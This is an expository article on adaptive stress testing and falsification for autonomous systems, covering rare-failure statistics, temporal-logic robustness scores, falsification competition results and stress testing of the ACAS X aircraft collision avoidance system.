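# Adaptive stress testing and falsification of autonomous systems, and what they offer language-model oversight

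## Why rare failures escape ordinary testing

Adaptive stress testing and falsification are methods for finding the situations in which an automated system fails. Both run the system in a simulator and steer the simulation towards conditions likely to cause failure, whereas ordinary testing relies on failures turning up by chance. Engineers developed these methods for machines whose failures are rare but serious, such as engine and transmission controllers, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars. Researchers have since tried the same ideas on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which may also give a harmful answer only once in many thousands of conversations.

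### The common set-up

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) put these methods into a single framework in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A cyber-physical system is software and machinery interacting over time, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. A driverless car turning left across oncoming traffic can illustrate the framework.

The *system under test* is whatever may fail, here the program that steers and brakes the car. A simulator computes what happens at the junction from moment to moment. *Disturbances* are the uncertain conditions in the system's surroundings that a test can set, such as how fast an oncoming driver approaches, how much noise the car's radar has, or whether a cyclist appears from behind a bus. The *base distribution* is a probability model of how those disturbances occur in ordinary traffic, which testers build from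 recorded data or expert judgement. The *failure event* is the outcome that counts as a failure, defined precisely enough for a computer to check. For the left turn, it could be any contact between the car and another road user.

Suppose the turn takes ten seconds and the simulator works in half-second steps. At each of the twenty steps, the test selects a disturbance, the car's software sets the steering and braking from its simulated sensor readings, and the simulator updates everyone's position. Because the software and the simulator stay fixed, the sequence of disturbances, x, determines the whole run, and the base distribution gives that sequence a probability, p(x). With only ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that simulated a million turns a second would need about three million years to try them all.

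Corso and colleagues treat the system as a black box, so the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without needing to look inside the software. This is why the method works for neural networks far too large to analyse, and why people thought of extending it to language models.

The main weakness is the base distribution, the model of how roads and drivers behave. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) concede in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that an accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate this behaviour. If cyclists emerge from behind buses twice as often as the model assumes, the computed crash rate will be wrong however many simulations testers run.

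### What random testing costs

*Random testing*, also called naive or direct Monte Carlo, draws test cases from the base distribution and counts the failures. Testing a car on public roads is much the same, with the real world in place of the simulator.

If a car fails with probability F on each mile, independently of every other mile, its chance of completing n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below F, a tester needs enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%. The required distance is n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F), or about 3/F when F is small. American drivers have a rate close to one death per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a car's rate is below that would take about 300 million miles without a death.

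In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock used the actual American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and calculated that the test would require 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Its successor, Waymo, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, though these miles were not failure-free.

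Even a perfect record of that length would only set an upper limit on the death rate. To measure the rate itself, a tester has to see a fair number of failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

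Simulation removes the danger and most of the expense of testing, but it does not reduce the number of random runs needed. O'Kelly and colleagues give the general rule that estimating a failure probability p to a relative error e takes about 1/(p e²) random runs. In N runs a tester expects Np failures, and chance moves that count up or down by about its square root, so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). Setting this equal to e and solving for N gives the rule. If the system fails once in 100,000 runs, a tester who accepts a 10% error needs about 100 failures, and therefore about ten million runs. Because e is only one standard error, achieving the same 10% error with the 95% confidence that Kalra and Paddock asked for would take nearly four times as many.

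How long ten million runs take depends on the simulator. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues used a car-racing simulation that took up to a minute per run. At a minute per run, ten million runs would take one machine 19 years. Sinha and colleagues also point out that the rule makes better systems harder to evaluate. Halving the failure rate doubles the number of runs needed to measure it.

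Testers can easily miss rare failures, as an experiment at the AI company DeepMind shows. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to keep a simulated human body standing. The finished program let the body fall about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who ran 10,000 random attempts would have had roughly a 9% chance of seeing a fall. The tester would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance, more than the program's entire training had used. The researchers also tried to rank 50 versions of the program by reliability, but 36 of them never failed under random testing, so the results could not separate the reliable versions from the lucky ones.

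### Three tasks, three answers

Corso and colleagues divide safety testing into three tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any sequence of disturbances that produces the failure event, however improbable. *Most-likely failure* analysis is the search for the failing sequence with the highest p(x). Estimating the *failure probability* means calculating how often the system fails when disturbances come from the base distribution, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing sequences.

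These can lead an engineer in quite different directions, even though they sound like refinements of one another. The figures below are invented and apply to a single left turn.

| What happens during the turn | Distinct sequences | Probability of each | Total probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming car accelerates on ice while the radar cuts out | 1 | 0.01 in a million | 0.01 in a million | Crash |
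| An oncoming driver runs a red light | 1 | 4 in a million | 4 in a million | Crash |
| A cyclist emerges from behind a bus, at one of 20 combinations of speed and timing | 20 | 0.5 in a million | 10 in a million | Crash |
| Everything else | Very many | Varies | The remainder | No crash |

Falsification looks for any crash, so it may well find the icy-road crash and stop there. The most likely single failure is the red-light crash. The failure probability is 14.01 in a million per turn, and the cyclist scenario accounts for 71% of it, although no single version of that scenario is as likely as the red-light crash. Fixing the icy-road crash would barely reduce the failure probability, while fixing the red-light crash would remove 29% of crashes but leave the more common cyclist crashes. Random testing would need about 214,000 simulated turns for a 95% chance of producing any crash.

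Somebody debugging an early prototype needs a real failure to study, and even an improbable one may expose a flaw in the software, while a regulator deciding whether to certify the car needs the failure rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that for systems in unstructured surroundings, such as city streets, it is trivial to show that failures exist, so only their frequency and relative likelihood are informative. This seems right for a mature car, because some other driver can always cause a crash.

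Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that a good estimate of the failure probability also accomplishes the other two tasks. Estimation produces a collection of failures; any of them is enough for falsification, and the one with the highest probability is the most likely failure. They tested a neural network that detects runways in images, varying only the angle of the aircraft's approach and its distance from the runway. Failures are easier to find in two dimensions than in twenty steps of traffic, where estimation takes more testing than falsification. Uesato and colleagues explain that failure search requires only a single failure, while efficient estimation requires samples from all the possible failures. The usual technique for estimation is importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases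 more often than they occur and then reweights the results to recover the true rate.

### How a search finds its way

A random test yields one bit of information, crash or no crash, and the result is nearly always no crash. The simulator can also measure how close each run came to a crash. If the car clears an oncoming vehicle by six metres in one run, and by only two when the oncoming vehicle is slightly faster, the tester knows to try higher speeds long before anything crashes. Corso and colleagues call such a score a cost function. The closest distance between two vehicles is a common choice. For requirements written in a formal language, the equivalent is *robustness*, a signed number that is negative when a run violates the specification.

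Such scores can also mislead. Speeding up the oncoming car might shrink the gap to half a metre but, beyond a certain speed, cause the software to wait instead of turning. A search that follows only improvements will get stuck at half a metre and never try the cyclist. For some failures, the score doesn't change gradually as the search gets closer. The DeepMind team recorded only whether the simulated body had fallen, and with so few falls there was hardly any signal to guide a search.

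*Reinforcement learning* is one way to run the search. A program observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its choices to increase its reward. In safety testing, the actions are disturbances and the reward favours failure, so the program might learn to control traffic in ways that make a car fail, while the car's own software stays fixed. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning, or a related technique that builds a tree of possible continuations, with a reward that also favours probable disturbances. AST therefore searches for the most likely failure, while falsification searches for any failure.

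### Search and proof

Neither method can show that a system is safe, because there may be a failing sequence that it never tried. A single crash is enough to disprove the claim that a car never crashes. Random testing can at least put a limit on the crash rate. After 300,000 crash-free turns from the base distribution, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. A steered search that finds no crash in 300,000 turns doesn't support any such limit, because it doesn't sample cases in the proportions in which they occur.

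Corso and colleagues survey measures of coverage that might fill the gap, such as the size of the largest untested region in the space of disturbance sequences. These measures are hard to compute when the sequences have many dimensions. In a plain-language companion to the survey, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

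Unlike testing, formal verification can in principle prove that failures are absent, because it represents the system as a mathematical model and considers every possible execution. This becomes impractical as systems grow. Verification works for small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for it. Verification also requires somebody to specify correct behaviour. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that was correct depends on who else was near the junction, and on exceptions that no specification is likely to list in full.

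A proof also covers only the conditions it assumes. Other researchers had formally verified a neural-network controller for a toy driving task, for every starting position in a given range, provided that the car started from rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed instead, and the controller failed in about 1.6 of every 100,000 runs, a rate they measured with 50 million random runs. The proof was sound, but it did not cover a car that was already moving. Search and proof are better thought of as complements, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both.

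For large systems, though, search is often the only feasible option. Uesato and colleagues point out that in real-world evaluation the main costs are running the system and paying people to supervise it. A car simulator can detect collisions automatically, so the main limit is the number of simulator runs. A language model can generate answers quickly, but deciding which ones are failures takes longer and may require a chemist or a lawyer. At one minute per answer, reviewing ten million answers would occupy a full-time reader for more than 80 years. Testers must therefore decide how to use a limited number of simulator runs or hours of expert review.

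## Falsification of engine and transmission controllers

Researchers who test engine and transmission controllers usually write their specifications in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements about quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed. The logic also defines the robustness score that guides the search for a failure.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Signal temporal logic starts with simple comparisons, such as "speed is below 120", and joins them with words like "and", "always" and "eventually". "Always" means at every moment in a stated period, and "eventually" means at least one moment in that period. Each kind of requirement has a rule for calculating its robustness, the signed margin by which a run satisfied it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard rules,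 which amount to the following.

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Speed is below 120 at time t | 120 − speed(t) |
| A and B | min(robustness of A, robustness of B) |
| Always A, between times a and b | The lowest robustness of A at any moment from a to b |
| Eventually A, between times a and b | The highest robustness of A at any moment from a to b |

The score of an "always" requirement is its lowest margin at any moment, because a single violation breaks it. The score of an "eventually" requirement is its highest margin, because the condition only has to hold once. "Not" reverses the sign of a margin, and "or" takes the larger of two margins.

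Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds of a drive. A run whose speed peaks at 113 in that time scores 120 − 113 = 7, while one that peaks at 121 scores −1 and has broken the requirement.

The rules also work when one requirement sits inside another. In a common benchmark, five cars follow one another. At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the fourth and fifth cars must reach at least 15 at some point in the next 30 seconds. To score a run, the computer finds the widest gap in each 30-second stretch, subtracts 15, and takes the lowest result. Even a complicated requirement gives a single number, and falsification means finding inputs that make that number negative.

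### When one quantity hides another

The specification might also require the engine to stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) at all times. If the engine peaked at 4,455 rpm in the run whose speed peaked at 113, its margin would be 45. The robustness of the two limits together would be min(7, 45) = 7, which is the speed margin, even though the engine came within 1% of its limit and the speed only within 5.8%. If the search then found pedal inputs that took the engine to 4,490 rpm at the same top speed, the score would still be 7, although the run would have almost broken the specification.

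The combined score depends on the choice of units. In revolutions per second, the same engine margin is 0.75, so the combined score would be 0.75 and would depend on the engine margin instead of the speed margin. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the *scale problem* in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. The problem is probably common, because most industrial requirements have the form "whenever A happens, B must follow", and A and B are often different quantities.

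Their example is a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. This means that at every moment, either the engine must be at 4,000 rpm or less, or the speed must be above 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 30, the margins for these two conditions are 1,000 and 10. The score for an "or" is the larger margin, so the score here is 1,000, and it stays at 1,000 however much the car slows down at the same rpm.

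One remedy is to divide each margin by the size of the quantity. In the earlier example, dividing by the limits gives 0.058 for the speed and 0.010 for the engine, so the score follows the engine, as it should. Corso and colleagues point out that this normalisation requires the range of each quantity, which testers may not know in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as multiplication and addition, doesn't solve the problem either.

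Their own solution is to work on one margin at a time instead of combining them. They treat the choice between margins as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between finding the best machine and using it. Here the machines are the speed limit and the engine limit. On each turn, the program picks one limit and tries to reduce only that margin. Its reward is how far the margin fell relative to its earlier values, so switching from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour made almost no difference to the results. In this example, breaking either limit is enough to violate the requirement. Requirements with "or" need a more complicated version of the method, because both parts have to fail at the same moment.

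### The search loop

S-TaLiRo and Breach are well-established falsification tools that work with Simulink, the industry-standard software for modelling controllers. A driver could move the pedals in infinitely many ways, so the tools first reduce the input to a short list of numbers. In one common set-up for an automatic transmission, seven numbers specify the throttle at evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds, three more specify the brake, and the software fills in the values between them.

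The tool proposes ten numbers, simulates the drive, calculates the robustness, and uses the results so far to choose the next ten. It stops when the robustness drops below zero or the simulation budget runs out.

Tools differ mainly in how they choose the next input. *Simulated annealing* makes a small random change to the current input and keeps it if the robustness falls. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the robustness, often at first and rarely later, so that it can move on from an input that no small change would improve. *Nelder-Mead* maintains a small set of inputs, eleven in this case, and repeatedly replaces the worst with a point on the far side of the others. S-TaLiRo offers both. Zhang and colleagues, who built their program on Breach, used *CMA-ES*, which draws a batch of inputs from a probability distribution centred on its best guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution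 towards the inputs with the lowest robustness. *Tree search* can build an input one stretch of time at a time, trying more continuations of the openings that led to low robustness while still exploring those it has tried less.

When a model takes hours to simulate once, a tool can build a *surrogate*, a fast approximate copy. ARIsTEO, which builds on S-TaLiRo, fits a surrogate to a real run, searches the surrogate for a failure, and then tries the failing input on the real model. If the real model doesn't fail, ARIsTEO uses that run to improve the surrogate and searches again. Another tool, FReaK, uses a surrogate simple enough for an optimisation program to calculate its lowest-robustness run directly.

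### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify systems of this kind, has a falsification category. Ten of its requirements concern a simulated automatic transmission, and three concern an engine controller that regulates the mix of air and fuel. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams run their own experiments, and the organisers check most of the submitted inputs to confirm that they break the requirement.

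The table shows some results from *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) for inputs that change only in steps. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets. Uniform sampling picks inputs at random from the permitted ranges, not from a base distribution.

| Requirement | Uniform sampling | ATheNA (simulated annealing) | ARIsTEO (surrogate) | ForeSee (tree search) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
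|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (83) | 10 (22) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (31) | 10 (40) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 4 (982) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
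| From 1 to 5 s after a sudden throttle change, the fuel mix is within 0.8% of its target | 0 | 9 (242) | 10 (6) | 10 (2.5) | Not entered | 10 (1.3) |

The first requirement shows why steering the search can matter. In the version of the test that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used, holding the throttle fully open at the first three of its seven settings and closing it afterwards brought the car to 119.6 at 20 seconds, a robustness of 0.4. Full throttle throughout brought it to 120.2. Only an input with full throttle and no braking can violate this requirement. Uniform sampling almost never produces such an input, and it found none in 15,000 simulations. ATheNA failed too, even though its developers had steered it towards high throttle and low braking.

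GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs, succeeded on the first simulation in every trial. This is probably due more to knowledge of cars than to skill at searching, judging by an experiment with a similar tool. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues first gave a smaller OpenAI model only numbered inputs and robustness scores. It needed an average of 25 simulations to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten trials. When they added the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", the average fell to 1.4 and every trial succeeded. The benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so it may have been in the models' training data.

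That knowledge helps less with gears. On the fourth-gear requirement, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as uniform sampling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool never found a violation in ten trials of 100 simulations each, using smoothly varying inputs. They explain that gears are whole numbers, so the robustness takes only fixed values, such as 0.5, and the search has no gradient to follow. Their tool still matched or beat the best 2025 entry on 14 of 21 requirements. It takes about 82 seconds to propose and run each simulation on the transmission model, so it makes most sense when the simulations themselves are slow.

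A steered search can also do worse than uniform sampling. On the fourth requirement in the table, uniform sampling succeeded in all ten trials and ARIsTEO in four. The scale problem may be partly responsible, because this requirement combines engine speed in the thousands with car speed in the tens. ForeSee, which was designed for that problem, scores one part of a requirement numerically, treats the other parts as simply true or false, and uses tree search to decide which part to score. It succeeded every time, in about half as many simulations as uniform sampling.

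CRLFal was the most consistent of the 2026 tools on the transmission. It broke all ten requirements in every trial, although its developers allowed it only 100 simulations per trial instead of 1,500. It receives a reward after each stretch of a drive, based on how much that stretch contributed to breaking the requirement, rather than only a score at the end. FReaK, which wasn't entered in 2026, was stronger still in 2025, when it broke the 120 speed limit in every trial after fewer than five simulations on average (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

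The organisers declined to name a winner in either year, which seems right because the simulation counts don't include the human effort that went into the tools. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote hints for it by hand, and the team behind another tool, FlexiFal, chose some of its settings by trial and error. No tool in either year found a violation of SB2, one of the competition's artificially generated requirements.

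When a search finds no failures, testers want to know how much of the input space could still fail. Part-X was the only 2026 entry that estimated this, and its estimates are hard to trust. For a requirement about second gear, uniform sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail. Part-X's lower and upper limits on that share were both zero, even though it had found failures in all ten of its trials.

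### Worst failure or likeliest failure

Robustness ignores how likely a run is. A run that reaches 150 scores lower than one that reaches 121, even if no driver would ever produce the first and the second happens every day. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as the key difference between falsification, which looks for the failure with the lowest robustness, and adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. In practice, many falsification tools stop at the first failure they find, but the score still favours extreme inputs. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) concludes that traditional falsification is poorly suited to self-driving cars because it ignores probability.

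The transmission benchmark allows full throttle and full braking at the same time, so the inputs can be strange. To find a failure in first gear, ATheNA's developers steered the search towards throttle settings of 35%, 0% and 50%, with the brake pressed as hard as possible for 25 seconds. Hardly anyone drives like that, so a failure found this way may have little bearing on how the gearbox behaves on the road. Violations can also be tiny. *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2018) reports that S-TaLiRo found an input that violated an engine requirement by about 0.00006.

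Testers can exclude some of these cases without a full probability model. They can narrow the range of permitted inputs, for instance by forbidding full throttle and full braking together, or penalise inputs that break a rule. Corso and colleagues describe a project that penalised simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws. These measures remove absurd inputs but don't show which of the remaining failures are more likely.

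Ranking failures by likelihood requires a base distribution, and testers often don't have a reliable one. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no traffic data for their driving experiments, so they chose the probabilities by hand. In each 0.18-second time step, another car had a 1 in 100 chance of a moderate burst of acceleration and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hard one. With those probabilities, a crash that needs one hard burst is about ten times as likely as a crash that needs two moderate ones. If they had set the chance of a hard burst at 1 in 100,000, the order would have been reversed. When testers guess the probabilities, the "most likely" failure is partly a guess too, though a falsifying input still shows that the simulated system can fail.

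Likelihood is also a poor guide when someone chooses the inputs on purpose. A person tampering with a car's sensor signals can pick an input that would occur once in a billion ordinary drives and reuse it on every car with the same software. Any failing input an attacker can produce therefore deserves attention, however rare it is in normal use. When nobody is trying to cause a failure and testers have good records of how disturbances occur, likelihood is a better guide than robustness, because engineers who work through failures in order of robustness may spend their time on ones that no driver will ever meet.

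## Adaptive stress testing of the ACAS X aircraft collision avoidance system

Adaptive stress testing began in air traffic, where radar records of how pilots fly give testers good data on how disturbances occur. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) to test a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing for airliners. A fuller journal article by Lee and colleagues (2020) contains most of the results.

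### What TCAS and ACAS X do

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system in case air traffic control and the pilots' lookout fail to keep two aircraft apart. Since 1993 the United States has required many airliners to carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II). It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. If another aircraft becomes a possible threat, the pilot gets a warning called a *traffic advisory*. If the threat grows, the pilot gets an instruction called a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. When both aircraft carry the system, the two systems exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots in the same vertical direction.

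TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Their specification runs to 744 pages, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The designers of ACAS X instead built a probabilistic model of how pilots and aircraft move, and assigned penalties to near collisions and to alerts. A computer then scored each advisory in advance for every combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds and time to collision. In flight, the system looks up these scores in a large table.

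The designers of ACAS X wanted fewer collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In nearly six million simulated encounters, the probability of an NMAC was 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X. On another set of encounters, ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS. Some risk always remains, because pilots take time to react and a system that alerted early enough for every case would alert far too often. Lee and colleagues wanted to know what the remaining NMACs looked like.

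The FAA supplied ACAS X as a binary, a compiled program without its source code. The testers could start it, give it sensor readings one second at a time, and read its advisories. The program estimates the other aircraft's motion from successive readings, so it keeps a memory from one second to the next, which the testers could neither read nor set. This complicated tree search, which has to return to a promising moment in an earlier run and try a different continuation.

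The testers put the binary into a simulator in which two aircraft, both with ACAS X and error-free sensors, meet in an encounter of up to 50 seconds. The starting positions came from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data for the whole US airspace. The testers sampled positions likely to lead to an NMAC and held each one fixed throughout its search. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, and every second the model drew a change in airspeed, a vertical speed and a turn rate for each pilot. Simulated pilots carried on as before for exactly five seconds after a first advisory, or three seconds after a later one, and then followed the vertical instruction perfectly, while their turns and airspeed remained random.

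### The objective and the reward

Let xₜ be the disturbance in second t and sₜ the state of the whole simulation at that moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for the sequence of disturbances that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on condition that the run ends in the failure event, here an NMAC. The search program receives a reward with three parts.

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
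| Each second until the run ends | The logarithm of the probability density of that second's disturbance |
| The run ends in an NMAC | A fixed bonus, R |
| The run ends without an NMAC | −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest |

The log-densities of the steps sum to the log-likelihood of the whole path, so the total reward is that log-likelihood, plus R if the path ends in failure or minus the distance penalty d if it doesn't. The penalty guides the search until it finds a failure. After that, the search can increase the reward only by finding a more likely failure. A direct hit adds the same R as a pass at 90 feet, whereas a robustness score would keep falling as the violation got worse.

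Maximising this reward solves the original problem only if every failing path scores higher than every harmless one, which depends on R and on the units of distance. One of the failures that Lee and colleagues found had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose natural logarithm is about −39.8, so the path scores R − 39.8. Suppose that in a more likely run, with a density of 10⁻⁶ and so a log-likelihood of −13.8, the aircraft pass 600 feet apart. If distances are in feet, this harmless run scores −613.8, and the failing one scores higher even if R is zero. If they are in nautical miles, 600 feet is only about 0.1, so the harmless run scores −13.9 and the search would favour it unless R were greater than 25.9.

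In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) note that testers generally set R to zero. This choice is safe only when the distance penalty is much larger than the differences in log-likelihood between paths.

A density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is useful only for comparing the encounter's path with other paths. It isn't the probability of the encounter, because the disturbances are continuous and any exact sequence of them has a probability of zero. The comparison is rough when one path lasts longer than another, because each extra second multiplies the result by another density. The density also leaves out how likely the starting positions were.

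### Searching with random seeds

Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula whose output is determined by a starting number called the *seed*. Lee and colleagues used this to get around the hidden memory. Each second, the search program gives the simulator a seed. The simulator uses it to draw the pilots' manoeuvres from the base distribution, advances the encounter by a second, and returns the density of those manoeuvres, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance. If all the simulator's randomness comes from the seeds, the same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter. To return to second 20 of an earlier run, the program restarts the simulator and replays the first 20 seeds. This restores the memory inside ACAS X exactly, without anyone having to read it.

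The program chooses seeds by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds, and each branch from it is a possible next seed. One round of the search has four steps.

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, the program follows branches already in the tree. At each node it takes the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that earlier runs collected from that choice onwards, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the program has tried the seed. The constant c was 100.
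2. When it reaches a sequence that isn't in the tree, it adds it as a new node.
3. It completes the encounter with seeds picked at random.
4. It updates the averages along the path, and saves the whole run if its total reward is the highest so far.

The square-root term is larger for seeds that the program has seldom tried, which gives them another chance. Suppose the program has visited a node 100 times, and one seed has averaged −300 over 25 attempts while another has averaged −350 over four. The term adds 43 to the first average and 107 to the second, for totals of −257 and −243. The program therefore tries the second seed next, despite its worse average.

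The supply of seeds is practically unlimited, so a program that always tried new ones would never return to a good opening. A rule called *progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new seed at a node only while the node has fewer than kNᵃ seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and a to 0.85. A node with 100 visits may therefore hold about 25 seeds (0.5 × 100^0.85), with an average of four visits each. The program visits the start of the encounter in every run, so 2,000 runs allow about 320 seeds there.

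The drawback of seeds is that two neighbouring seeds produce unrelated manoeuvres. A falsification tool can increase the throttle slightly and check whether the score improves, but this search can't make a turn slightly tighter. It can only draw manoeuvres from the base distribution, keep the opening sequences that scored well, and draw again from there. This keeps most manoeuvres realistic, but it also means that a failure requiring one extremely unusual manoeuvre at a particular second would still be hard to find. Where a simulator lets testers set the disturbances directly, they can use deep reinforcement learning instead, as later work on self-driving cars did.

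The tree search would converge on the most likely failure if it had unlimited runs, but its result after a few thousand runs is only the most likely failure found so far.

### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs for each. Eighteen of the searches found a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The team studied plots of the flight paths and grouped the failures by hand.

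| Group | What happened | Analysts' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Badly timed crossing | The aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilots responded | Several encounters, usually with other contributing causes |
| High turn and vertical rates | In one example, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast | A very unlikely combination |
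| Manoeuvre against the advisory | A pilot flew the opposite way during the five-second delay, then obeyed | Very rare, and ACAS X seemed to resolve most such cases |
| Sudden manoeuvre | Two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one accelerated vertically towards the other | Even rarer than the model predicts |

The path with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ belongs to the first group. ACAS X instructed one pilot to climb while that pilot's aircraft was above the other. The aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began climbing from below, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The two aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover.

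The analysts grouped the failures using knowledge that wasn't in the simulator. For example, the simulator left out traffic advisories, but the analysts knew that a real pilot would have received one well before most of the sudden manoeuvres and would probably have avoided them. They also recognised that ACAS X could prevent some of these cases by intervening earlier, though this would cause more alerts in ordinary flight. The search had reduced 200,000 simulated encounters to 18 failures, few enough for people to study one at a time. For larger collections, Lee and colleagues point to their algorithm that categorises failures automatically.

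The 18% is a *find rate*, the share of searches that found a failure. We can infer very little from it about how often aircraft nearly collide, because the testers began with aircraft that were already likely to come close, the search steered both pilots towards an NMAC, and a single NMAC in 2,000 attempts counted as a success. The rate also rises with computing time, as Lee and colleagues showed by running the search for longer. The other 82 encounters are not necessarily safe.

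The three-aircraft searches found failures at a higher rate, 25 in 100, with half as many runs each. Their starting positions were artificial, because the testers spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them at the centre so that they would meet after about 40 seconds without intervention. In some failures, one aircraft was trapped between a second below it and a third descending from above, and it is unclear whether any advisory could have prevented an NMAC.

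Other three-aircraft failures came from a fault in the coordination messages. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, deciding which of the two will pass above the other. Usually one aircraft ends up above both of the others, one below both, and one in between. The middle aircraft receives conflicting messages and stays level while the others pass above and below it. But the three decisions can also form a cycle, with aircraft 1 above aircraft 2, aircraft 2 above aircraft 3, and aircraft 3 above aircraft 1. All three then receive conflicting messages and the same vertical instruction, so they continue towards one another without gaining vertical separation. One such path had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ and ended in an NMAC after 38 seconds.

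When Lee and colleagues reported this, the ACAS X developers said it was a known issue that the TCAS team was also working on. This is good evidence that the search can find a real design fault without guidance on where to look. It is weaker evidence that the search finds faults experts would otherwise miss, and the article mentions no design change prompted by a failure that the search revealed first.

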